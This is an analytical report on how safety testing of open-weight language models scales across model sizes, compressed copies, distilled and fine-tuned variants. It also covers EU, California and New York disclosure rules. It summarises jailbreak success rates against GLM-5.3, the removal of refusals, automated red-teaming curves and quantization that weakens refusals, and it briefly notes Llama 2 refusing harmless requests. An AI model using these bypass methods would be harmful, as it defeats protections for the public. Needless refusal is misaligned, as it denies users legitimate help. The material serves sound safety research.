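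Z.ai widened access by type of user, but over only two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work and have no plan to lift that requirement after two weeks. Z.ai's partners could find some flaws in that time, but the many organisations that have to install the resulting patches often need much longer.

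CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and found it better at hacking than any other open-weight model. Comparing it with GLM-5.2 therefore couldn't have shown that releasing it added no risk. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, published their own tests on 29 September. They found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

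Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open models are less safe. The comparison also favours closed models, because their developers can run protections on their own servers. Even so, it suggests that whatever Z.ai did to strengthen its controls in those two weeks did not make misuse much harder. Fasano and colleagues accept that the model can also help defenders.

The weights became available between four and five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the two models are as similar as Anthropic suggests, the large jump in ability that AISI had been unwilling to extrapolate took about as long to reach open-weight models as the smaller jumps before it. The release also changed the baseline for other companies. One that published a model in October could compare its hacking ability with that of GLM-5.3, and even a substantial improvement on GLM-5.2 would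 then have looked like no increase.

### The July letter and its critics

An industry letter against prohibiting open weights, signed by Nvidia and dozens of other companies, came out in the same month as Inkling. The best argument for the letter's position is that a ban would mostly restrict people who comply with it. Attackers could still use GLM-5.2 and thousands of other models already in circulation, while a country that banned new releases would deny its own defenders better ones.

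The companies' claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop is also well supported. Thinking Machines points out that researchers studying open weights learned how shallow refusal training is. They found, for example, that it mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Without that work, developers might still be relying on refusals for protection they don't provide. AISI, which does not advocate unrestricted release, says that some of its safety research requires access to weights.

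Dario Amodei and other critics can answer that knowing about a weakness is useful only to someone who can still fix it. After an open release, discovering how to remove refusals helps attackers permanently. GLM-5.3 strengthens this argument because outsiders documented its weak safeguards only after people had downloaded weights that could no longer be changed.

The existence of GLM-5.2 also doesn't justify publishing a much more dangerous model. Banning the first model that would help novices make a biological weapon would protect people from a danger that no public model yet posed, so the argument that comparable weights are already available wouldn't apply.

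Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed models. Their positions are also closer than the word "prohibit" suggests. AE Studio, which does research with Anthropic, said in a press release (2026) that Amodei named the two companies' work on "modular training" among the promising ways to make open-weight models safer. Thinking Machines publishes open weights but says releasing them indiscriminately is unsafe.

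Much of the remaining disagreement is about what developers should have to show before they publish a model. *Beyond the Binary (2026)* argues for a range of options between open and closed, and found large differences in safety practice between developers and between countries, with no commonly adopted standards. A law could allow open weights but require developers to test the variant they intend to publish, including with its refusals removed, and to release the results before the weights. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 would not have satisfied such a rule, because CAISI left the model's refusals in place and published the results about three weeks after the release.

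## Does safety testing keep pace with model size?

A smaller model is not always weaker, as the two Inkling models showed. Parameter count, capabilities and the number of variants can each grow independently, and each adds to a different part of the work of testing.

Testing a larger model mostly takes more computing. The model needs more or bigger chips to answer a prompt, but a tester spends about as long reading the answer. Size can still limit a test if the testers' hardware is too small. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) studied how models behave without their safeguards. They worked at FAR.AI, one of the organisations that later tested Inkling, and had eight Nvidia H100 chips. Their standard software could not handle the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so they wrote separate code for a compressed copy, and they could apply only one of their two techniques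 to it.

Testing more capable models requires more expertise. Most people can recognize an insult, but it takes a specialist to judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work. New capabilities also add risk areas to test. For example, there is little need to test a model for hacking if it can't write working code.

Extra variants multiply all of this work, except where the developer can safely infer one variant's results from another's.

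### The cost of measuring one variant

Meta's γ, the number of successful prompts per tester per hour, gives a rough idea of how much human work testing takes. For Llama 2 7B, γ fell from 1.8 to 0.45. If violations arrive independently and at a steady rate, the number found in a fixed time follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of k has a relative error of about 1/√k. A team that finds 25 violations therefore knows γ to within about 20%. Finding them takes 25/γ person-hours, which is about 14 at a γ of 1.8 and 56 at 0.45, so measuring the safer model as precisely takes four times as long.

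An error of 20% is still fairly large. If a team finds 25 violations in 56 hours, the 95% confidence interval for γ runs from about 0.29 to 0.66. A team that spent 56 hours on each of two variants would usually notice if one was twice as bad as the other, but would probably miss a 50% difference. Halving the error takes four times as many hours.

Llama 2 had four sizes of chat model, including the 34B. Three levels of precision for each would make 12 variants, and a developer might want a separate estimate for each of ten risk areas. The table shows the person-hours needed to find 25 violations in each case. The last row is hypothetical.

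| γ | One variant | 12 variants | 12 variants, ten risk areas each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 14 | 167 | 1,667 |
| 0.45 | 56 | 667 | 6,667 |
| 0.1 | 250 | 3,000 | 30,000 |

A large company could supply 6,667 hours. Meta's red team had more than 350 people, who would have needed to work about 19 hours each. But those hours cover only one round of measurement, which has to start over after every fix to the model.

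Testing would probably take longer than estimated, because violations are not independent. A tester who finds a wording that works can reuse it, so 25 violations may come from only three or four weaknesses. Violation rates would also differ across the ten risk areas, and an area where violations are five times rarer would take five times as long to yield the same number.

### What a perfect score shows

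A benchmark needs a different calculation, especially when the model passes every prompt. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n random prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, so a tester who sees no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

No failures on a random sample of 1,974 prompts, the size of Meta's test set for Llama 2, would put the failure rate below about 0.15%, or 1,500 unsafe answers per million similar requests. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 prompts without a failure. With three raters per answer, as Meta had, that means about 90,000 judgements for each variant.

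Dividing the prompts by risk area makes the result weaker. Ten areas would get about 197 prompts each, and a perfect score in one area would show only that its failure rate was below about 1.5%. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) recommends that model cards report each area separately, with confidence intervals, instead of a single safety score. This would show how uncertain each area's result is, but it would also produce some perfect scores by luck. If 12 variants each had a failure rate of 1.5% in all ten areas, about six of the 120 results would still be perfect.

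The rule also assumes the tester draws prompts at random from the requests the model will face. Attackers choose the prompts most likely to work, so a failure rate measured on ordinary requests can greatly underestimate how often their prompts succeed.

### Human red teams and larger models

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, tested whether larger models are harder for people to attack. They recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attempts to get harmful answers from Anthropic's models. The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters, and each size came in four types:

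- a plain model with one example conversation in its prompt
- a model prompted with 14 examples of good behaviour
- a model that wrote 16 answers and offered only the two least harmful
- a model trained with human feedback, like Llama 2's chat models.

The workers did not know which model they were testing. After each conversation, they rated their own success from 0 to 4, and a separate AI model scored how harmful the answers were.

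On the automated score, the models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no trend. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic had trained the human-feedback models to do well on that score. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type, but they were unreliable too. Three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, and their agreement with one another and with the original workers was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to success or failure.

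The experiment gives no evidence that size alone makes a model resistant. Any benefit came from combining size with safety training, and it appeared on only one of the two measures.

Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. At those rates, the whole set of nearly 39,000 attempts would have cost about $58,000 to $74,000. Ganguli and colleagues were not sure that the workers knew enough to judge answers about explosives or drug synthesis. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts, and some reused a template with a few words changed, so the set provides much less evidence than the same number of independent attempts would.

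### Dangerous ability behind the refusals

Refusal test results can look equally good at every model size while the underlying danger grows. Dombrowski and colleagues compared Llama 3 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion, with and without their safeguards. They measured each model's accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions about subjects relevant to weapons and hacking, and how often it complied with openly dangerous requests.

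On the biology questions, accuracy in the Llama family rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Guessing would score 25%. The published models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, although Llama 3.3 70B complied more often. Without safeguards, compliance rose to as high as 95%, and accuracy hardly changed.

Dombrowski and colleagues multiply accuracy by compliance to estimate each model's "effective dangerous capabilities". If the smallest and largest Llama models both complied 95% of the time, they would score about 0.52 and 0.81. With safeguards, most of the models scored below 0.05 regardless of size. The safety gap, which is the difference between scores with and without safeguards, widened as models grew in both families.

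A developer that runs only refusal tests will miss this growth, no matter how many prompts it uses. OpenAI avoided this problem by testing gpt-oss-120b with malicious fine-tuning, and the trend supports its choice to test the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

The estimate is rough. A model that picks the right answer from four options may not be able to write correct instructions, and the multiplication assumes the model is equally accurate on harmless and dangerous questions. The study also covered only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning.

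### When the model is more capable than the tester

A red team may also find fewer failures because the model has become more capable than its testers. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, using AI models as both attackers and targets. They removed the refusals from 22 open-weight attackers and paired them with 29 targets, for more than 600 pairs. Each attacker tried to get answers to 50 harmful requests using four automated methods that imitate human red teamers. They measured each model's general ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge.

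More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets generally resisted better. Success dropped sharply once the target's ability exceeded the attacker's. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve to the results:

logit(success) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

Here logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x), and success is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt works. When attacker and target have the same score, the curve predicts success on about 31% of requests. Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human red teamer is equivalent to a model scoring 0.898. The curve predicts that this person would succeed on about 11% of requests against a target scoring 0.95.

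If this is right, a human team's γ will fall as models improve, even if a stronger attacker could still succeed. A lower γ takes more work to measure and is also harder to interpret, because the model may be safer or the testers may be outmatched.

Open weights make this worse because the published target stays the same while attackers improve. On the same curve, against a target that scores 0.6, an attacker scoring 0.5 succeeds on about 18% of requests and one scoring 0.8 succeeds on about 71%.

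But safety training can outweigh general ability. The three published Llama 2 chat models and Llama 3 8B resisted attacks much better than the curve predicts. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training, and note that Llama 2 also tended to refuse harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the trend.

The forecast for human testers is less certain than the results for AI attackers. It represents a person by a single assumed exam score, although people carry what they learn from one attempt to the next. A weak model trained specifically to attack other models might also do better than its general ability predicts.

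### Whether compressed copies keep their refusals

Experiments on model size usually compare the versions that developers publish, but many people run a compressed copy, often one made by a third party. Compression can affect refusals, so these copies need to be tested separately.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and compression format, across six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, the quality of ordinary answers stayed within two percentage points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular ways of storing parameters at 4 bits. A developer that checked only quality would probably have approved all nine.

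Compression hardly changed the safety of other copies. In Kadadekar's tests of formats with five or more bits, no model's refusal rate, as scored by an AI judge, moved by more than three percentage points. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), Google's Gemma 7B gave safe answers 92.9% of the time at full precision and between 92.4% and 93.7% in four compressed formats. A fifth format made 99.8% of its answers invalid, a failure any developer would notice.

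Compression can also make a model refuse more. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), the same 4-bit format affected three small chat models differently. In a test that made refusing unusually difficult, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful answers rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. On 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, but it also more often refused harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

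Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had these effects. Compression changes each parameter slightly, so Kaya made copies with random changes of equal size, which had an average effect close to zero. Reversing the direction of the real changes reversed the effect on behaviour, and making them larger or smaller changed the effect roughly in proportion. The pattern of rounding errors therefore mattered. The number of bits was a poor guide to the effect, since another common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, shifted neither of the two models that had changed.

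A developer thus has to compare each compressed copy with its original, but may be able to skip some of the work. At 8 bits, Kaya found that individual answers often changed but overall rates did not shift significantly, which supports CAISI's decision to test GLM-5.2 at that precision. The accuracy scores that Meta published for its 4-bit copies of Muse Glimmer are much weaker evidence about their refusals. Kadadekar devised a quick check that looks for changes in how refusals begin and how long they are. It cleared 23 of 45 compressed copies and flagged every dangerous one for full testing. This would roughly halve the work, but Kadadekar tuned the check on the same 45 copies, so it may do worse on new ones.

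The measured effect of compression on safety also depends on the benchmark. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) found that two compression methods performed similarly on one safety benchmark, but only one of them caused a large loss on another. All these findings come from small models. Large models may be more stable, but a developer of an 800-billion-parameter model should not assume so without testing.

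### Distilled and fine-tuned models

Llama 2 34B learned partly from the 70B's answers, and Muse Glimmer from Spark's. Training on another model's answers can pass on safe behaviour, but recent experiments show that it can also weaken the safe behaviour the student already had. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes three student models that learned from a teacher using only harmless material. Attacks on all three then succeeded more often on most safety benchmarks, and almost three times as often in the worst cases. Formatting the training examples differently from ordinary chat reduced the damage.

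Even distillation meant to improve safety can reduce it. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher, against which 3.1% of jailbreaks succeeded. The students became less safe, possibly because they learned and amplified the teacher's rare mistakes. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that students pick up a disproportionate share of their teachers' errors, which gives this explanation some support.

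Better training may avoid some of these losses. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports an attempt to transfer safety from a 1.7B teacher model to a student model, Llama-3.2-3B. Training the student on a mix of safety and general material worked better than training it on safety material alone, which made it less useful and easier to attack. A good result for the teacher is therefore a reason to expect a good result for the student, but the developer still has to test the student's refusals.

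The effect of fine-tuning on safety is even less predictable. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B succeeded more often after harmless fine-tuning on mathematics, code, or classifying the sentiment of reviews. But *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning could make the same model look safer or less safe, depending on the benchmark and on who or what judged the answers. A model trained to answer only yes or no may lose the ability to write coherent paragraphs, and can then fail to give harmful instructions because it can't give instructions at all.

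No developer can test every fine-tuned version of its models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 derivatives of just four small models on Hugging Face. At 56 hours per derivative, finding 25 violations in each would take about 150,000 hours, or a year's work for about 75 people. The original developer can reasonably test the variants it publishes and a few deliberately altered ones. Whoever makes a derivative is better placed to test it, and can do so more easily if the original developer publishes tests that anyone can run.

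### What automated red teaming can and cannot speed up

Automating attacks removes much of the limit set by human working hours. In the experiment by Panfilov and colleagues, an attacker could collect up to 5,000 answers from one target by trying each of 50 requests 25 times with each of four methods. Eight such runs would yield more answers than the total number of conversations Ganguli's 324 workers had. A developer can also rerun the same attacks on every new variant, which makes automation particularly useful after a fix or a change of format.

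Attacks on a small model can reveal weaknesses in a larger one. *AdversaBench* (2026) generated prompts that made an 8B model reason badly, ignore instructions or misuse tools, and found that they also worked on a much stronger 70B model. Developers can use less compute by searching for failures on the small model first. But tests on the small model can't establish that the large one is safe, because the large one may have weaknesses of its own.

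Developers usually have another AI model judge which of the thousands of answers are harmful. The judge misses real failures if it is too lenient and reports false ones if it is too strict. *AdversaBench* uses three judges and a fourth to settle disagreements, which at least shows when the first three differ.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared AI judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open-weight models under attack. The judges' accuracy often fell close to chance, although earlier studies had reported high agreement with people. Attacks produce unusual text, and judges tested on one model's ordinary answers may misjudge another's. But the human labellers saw only answers that an initial AI judge had flagged as harmful. Leaving out the obvious refusals makes the task harder, so the result doesn't measure how often AI judges err in general.

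Repeated attempts make a false alarm much more likely. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and the model safely answers 25 attempts at the same request. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. A developer that counts any flagged answer as a success for the attacker would report a success rate of about 22% for a model that never failed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirm as harmful. This reduces the effect of false alarms but can't account for failures the judge missed.

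Kaya's judge made the opposite mistake, finding harm in 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers in the difficult test, where human labellers found it in 38.3%. A length limit cut off many of the answers just as the model began to comply. The judge usually classified an answer as harmful only if it contained harmful content, whereas the labellers counted a clear start. The judge's errors also affected the comparison between variants. Harm increased after compression by 6.2 points according to the judge and by 19.4 points according to the human labels, though the latter figure has a wide margin of error.

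A small amount of human work can check a large automated test, as Kaya's method shows. Kaya labelled every pair of answers where the judge had rated the original model and its compressed copy differently, plus a random sample of the other pairs, without knowing which model had written which answer. Only one person did the labelling, which is a weakness. A developer could have several people label the same answers and bring in specialists for the technical ones.

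Specialists are hardest to replace at judging whether an answer would actually help someone cause harm. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated a model's willingness to comply, so they could count useless instructions as harmful. That is a sensible way to test refusals, but it doesn't show whether the model makes a biological weapon easier to build. People also invent attacks that programs miss. Panfilov and colleagues note that automated searches did not find several strategies first discovered by humans, though these worked on many models once known.

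### Tests that models have outgrown

Automation also can't fix a test that has become too easy, as happened with OpenAI's older set of forbidden requests. Inkling, Inkling-Small and GLM-5.2 score within 0.2 percentage points of one another on StrongReject, the benchmark of known jailbreaks, so it is of little use for ranking them.

Capability tests also struggle to keep pace with models. METR, which reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, said in 2026 that its own tasks no longer measure the strongest models reliably. When a model completes nearly every task in a test, the result shows only the least it can do. A developer deciding whether to publish weights needs to know the most it could do, so easy tests are inadequate for the most capable models, where a mistake would be most serious.

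Harder tests take time to build, and publishing one can spoil it if later models train on the answers. A developer also needs people to attempt the same tasks, or it won't know what a high score means.

Developers have often left little time for such work. The last stage of safety work on Llama 2, gpt-oss and GLM-5.3 took less than a month for each model, but these periods covered different kinds of work and don't show that testing is getting shorter. About 83 testers could complete the 6,667 hours in the table above in two 40-hour weeks if nothing they found needed fixing.

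## What rules require and developers disclose about variants

Developers rarely have time to test every variant fully. The European Union has detailed rules on when they may rely on results from another variant instead. Laws in California and New York apply to fewer models and leave more to the developer.

### When the EU's strictest duties apply

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which are as capable as the most advanced models and could cause large-scale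 harm to, for example, public health or security. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add other models to this group.

A common estimate of the number of operations used to train a model is six times its number of parameters times its number of training tokens. For Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, this gives about 8 × 10²² for the 7B model, 4 × 10²³ for the 34B and 8 × 10²³ for the 70B. If Meta released the family today, the 7B would fall just short of the general-purpose threshold. The larger models would exceed it but remain far below the threshold for systemic risk.

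OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was probably below that threshold too. Its training took 2.1 million H100-hours, which is less than 8 × 10²⁴ operations even if the chips ran at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic. So unless the Commission designates a model, the EU may not require a company to assess whether it could help with biological weapons, even when the company has good reason to test for that.

The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some of its documentation requirements. This exemption covers only part of one article and does not apply to models with systemic risk (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Excluding models with systemic risk makes sense because open weights let outsiders examine a dangerous model but do not make it less dangerous. A provider also loses the exemption if its licence restricts or charges for commercial use,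 according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Meta's commercial limits on Muse Spark Open might therefore disqualify that model even if it posed no systemic risk.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that someone who modifies a downloaded model becomes its provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

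The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes that the new provider of an ordinary model has to document only the modification, while the new provider of a model with systemic risk has to meet all the obligations for such models.

Few modifiers will reach these thresholds. Eight H100 chips running for a day can perform at most about 7 × 10²⁰ operations in 16-bit arithmetic. That may be enough to remove a model's refusals, but it is less than a thousandth of the fallback figure for models with systemic risk, which is 100 times the figure for ordinary models. Compressing a model usually takes even less computation. The rule therefore mainly affects companies that retrain a model extensively, and it does not cover some of the changes that make a model more dangerous with the least computation.

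The original provider cannot use the one-third rule. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the provider's later changes are always part of the same model's lifecycle, regardless of how much computing they use.

### Relying on an earlier assessment

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers companies a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories promise to identify and analyse a model's risks before putting it on the market, and to proceed only if they judge those risks acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards and assess the model again. They report the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

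Under the chapter, an assessment has to consider all the versions that together create a risk, including the most advanced ones, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. Testers must also match the abilities of likely attackers, for instance by fine-tuning the model, so measuring refusal rates alone would not be enough. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. That minimum is twice Z.ai's announced delay of GLM-5.3, although Z.ai may have done other testing before the announcement.

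A signatory can save some work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. It makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, and begins by choosing a reference model that meets three conditions:

- The reference model was on the market before the chapter came out on 10 July 2025, or it has passed a full assessment and the AI Office has the report.
- The signatory knows enough about the reference model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The chapter assumes this for a company's own models. For another company's model, the signatory needs everything that a full assessment would require, including the weights.
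- The signatory has no other reason to think the reference model's risks unacceptable.

The signatory then has to establish three things about the new model:

- It creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks. The signatory may disregard a negligible margin of error, or a small gain in capability that does not materially increase the risk.
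- No known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards or conditions of use could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and nothing else suggests that it has grown.

The signatory must leave a safety margin for uncertainty and justify the comparison in its report. If the new model passes, the signatory must still evaluate it internally, but does not have to use outside evaluators for that risk or give independent researchers free access after release. If the model passes for every risk, the signatory also does not have to update the report every six months or publish a summary of it.

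The first condition is lenient, because a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference without ever having had a full assessment. If the reference model loses its status, the chapter also gives the signatory six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. Six months may be tolerable for a closed model, which the company can restrict in the meantime, but people could keep copying an open-weight model throughout.

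The condition about knowledge of the reference model is stricter. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, but a rival would also need information such as how it was trained and safeguarded. A signatory could therefore hardly use K3 as a reference model, although Meta cited it when arguing that Muse Glimmer was safe to publish. The chapter does accept a comparison with public models for one purpose, exempting a signatory from protecting a model's weights against theft if people can already download the weights of a more capable model.

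### The test applied to three sizes

Suppose a developer trains models with 60, 150 and 400 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens each. Training takes about 1.1, 2.7 and 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the Act presumes that all three have systemic risk. The developer offers the 400B on its own servers, with filters for dangerous requests. After a full assessment, it judges the risks acceptable and sends its report to the AI Office. It now wants to publish the weights of the two smaller models, which have these invented scores:

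| Capability test | 400B, closed | 150B, to be opened | 60B, to be opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 62 | 55 | 41 |
| Hacking | 48 | 53 | 30 |

The 150B scores five points higher than the 400B on hacking, so it fails the benchmark condition for that risk unless the developer can show that the difference is immaterial. It meets the condition for biology, and the 60B meets it for both risks. A smaller model can outscore a larger one. For example, Inkling-Small did slightly better than the larger Inkling on software tests.

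Either smaller model could fail part of the test, because anyone who downloads it can run it without the filters. If the developer judged the 400B model's biological risk acceptable only because of those filters, it cannot apply that judgement to an open model. Both smaller models would need outside evaluation for biology despite their lower scores.

If the developer had also fine-tuned the 400B to remove its refusals, tested it without filters, and still found both risks acceptable, the 400B's assessment could cover both risks for the 60B and the biology risk for the 150B. OpenAI's inference from gpt-oss-120b to gpt-oss-20b resembles this second case. Meta's inference about Glimmer's hacking risk is closer to the first, since Meta had rated Spark partly on safeguards that worked only on its servers.

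A 20B model trained on the same data would take only 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, so it would normally fall outside the chapter altogether.

### Who has signed, and who enforces the rules

In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had refused to sign, and Thinking Machines, Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Many of the companies behind the most capable open-weight models had therefore not promised to use the test for similar models.

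A company that does not sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it does. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The comparison between variants depends on words such as "material" and "negligible", and this power is too recent for their meaning to be settled.

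### California and New York

California's governor approved SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so none of the three invented models would qualify.

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The report must include basic information such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish frameworks that cover how they assess catastrophic risks when deciding to deploy a model, use outside evaluators, and govern the process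 internally (Mayer Brown, 2025).

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". The term presumably covers training that greatly improves a model's hacking skills, but not a small correction. Compression and extra refusal training are harder to classify. The law also lacks an equivalent of the EU test for when an earlier variant's results are good enough, so developers have more freedom to infer one variant's safety from another's.

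California is stricter about timing and requires the developer to publish its report before or at release. Under the EU code, a signatory acting in good faith can send its full report to the AI Office up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. If the weights are already public by then, the AI Office cannot prevent a mistake it finds in the full report.

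New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 covered certain models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. That would have included some small variants that fall below a threshold based on training operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53, so the June bill is a poor guide to developers' final duties.

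The European and Californian reporting duties begin when a model is released or used. If SB 53 or the code had applied to Llama 2 in 2023, neither would have required Meta to explain publicly why it was withholding the 34B variant.

### Disclosure by open-weight developers

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each for whether a company discloses a particular fact about its flagship model or its practices. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, partly because the indicators were stricter. Of the 100, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged.

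Five of the companies had open-weight flagship models. The table shows the percentage of indicators each company satisfied on risks, safeguards built into the model, and the release process.

| Company and model | Risks | Safeguards | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 60 | 60 | 88 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 20 | 20 | 63 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
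| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 0 | 0 | 63 |
| Average of all 13 companies | 32 | 37 | 69 |

The open-weight developers averaged 40% on risks, and the closed ones about 28%. IBM and AI21 Labs account for that lead, because the other three open-weight developers averaged only 13%. Four of the 13 companies evaluated their model's risks before release and published the results at release: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Only IBM published the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests.

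A low score shows that a company disclosed little, but the company may have tested more than it reported. Scores also depend on how much effort companies put into the index. Seven companies prepared their own submissions, while Wan and colleagues compiled the information on DeepSeek, Alibaba and four others. Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai, did not reply to their invitation, and Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part.

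The index assesses one flagship model per company, which limits what it can show about variants. OpenAI's score, for instance, is for the closed o3 and does not cover gpt-oss. A company could document its flagship well while publishing several other variants with hardly any documentation. The indicators cover compression and the models the flagship is derived from, but none covers withheld variants or the hours spent on testing.

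A developer can score well on transparency overall without explaining a particular release decision. Meta received the top score, 54 out of 100, for Llama 2 in the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023. That edition included questions about how developers make release decisions, but Meta had not disclosed who decided to withhold the 34B model or how much red teaming would have been sufficient.

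By 2025, Meta ranked last among the six companies covered in all three editions. Stanford University (2025) attributes part of the change in scores to Meta's failure to publish a technical report for Llama 4. Meta published a long report on Muse Spark after the 2025 edition, so its score no longer describes its practice well.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other four, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, had all published open-weight models.

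### What model cards leave out

Transparency indexes concentrate on large companies, but people also download models from many other developers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. It found that 498 had a model card, 376 had safety-specific information and 106 had an acceptable use policy.

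The figure of 376 overstates safety disclosure because Chae and colleagues searched for keywords, such as terms related to chemical and biological weapons, and a keyword shows only that a card mentions a risk. Many safety sections gave general warnings without explaining how the model had been tested or when it had failed.

*AI Transparency Atlas*, a smaller study from December 2025, covers 100 Hugging Face model cards. More than 90% described the model's architecture, and about 65% addressed safety evaluation, often superficially. The two studies used different samples and methods, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but both found many cards with little usable information about safety tests.

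Popularity did not seem to improve documentation. In the larger study, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related terms a card contained. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many such terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. A developer that documents its models poorly apparently does not lose enough users to make it change.

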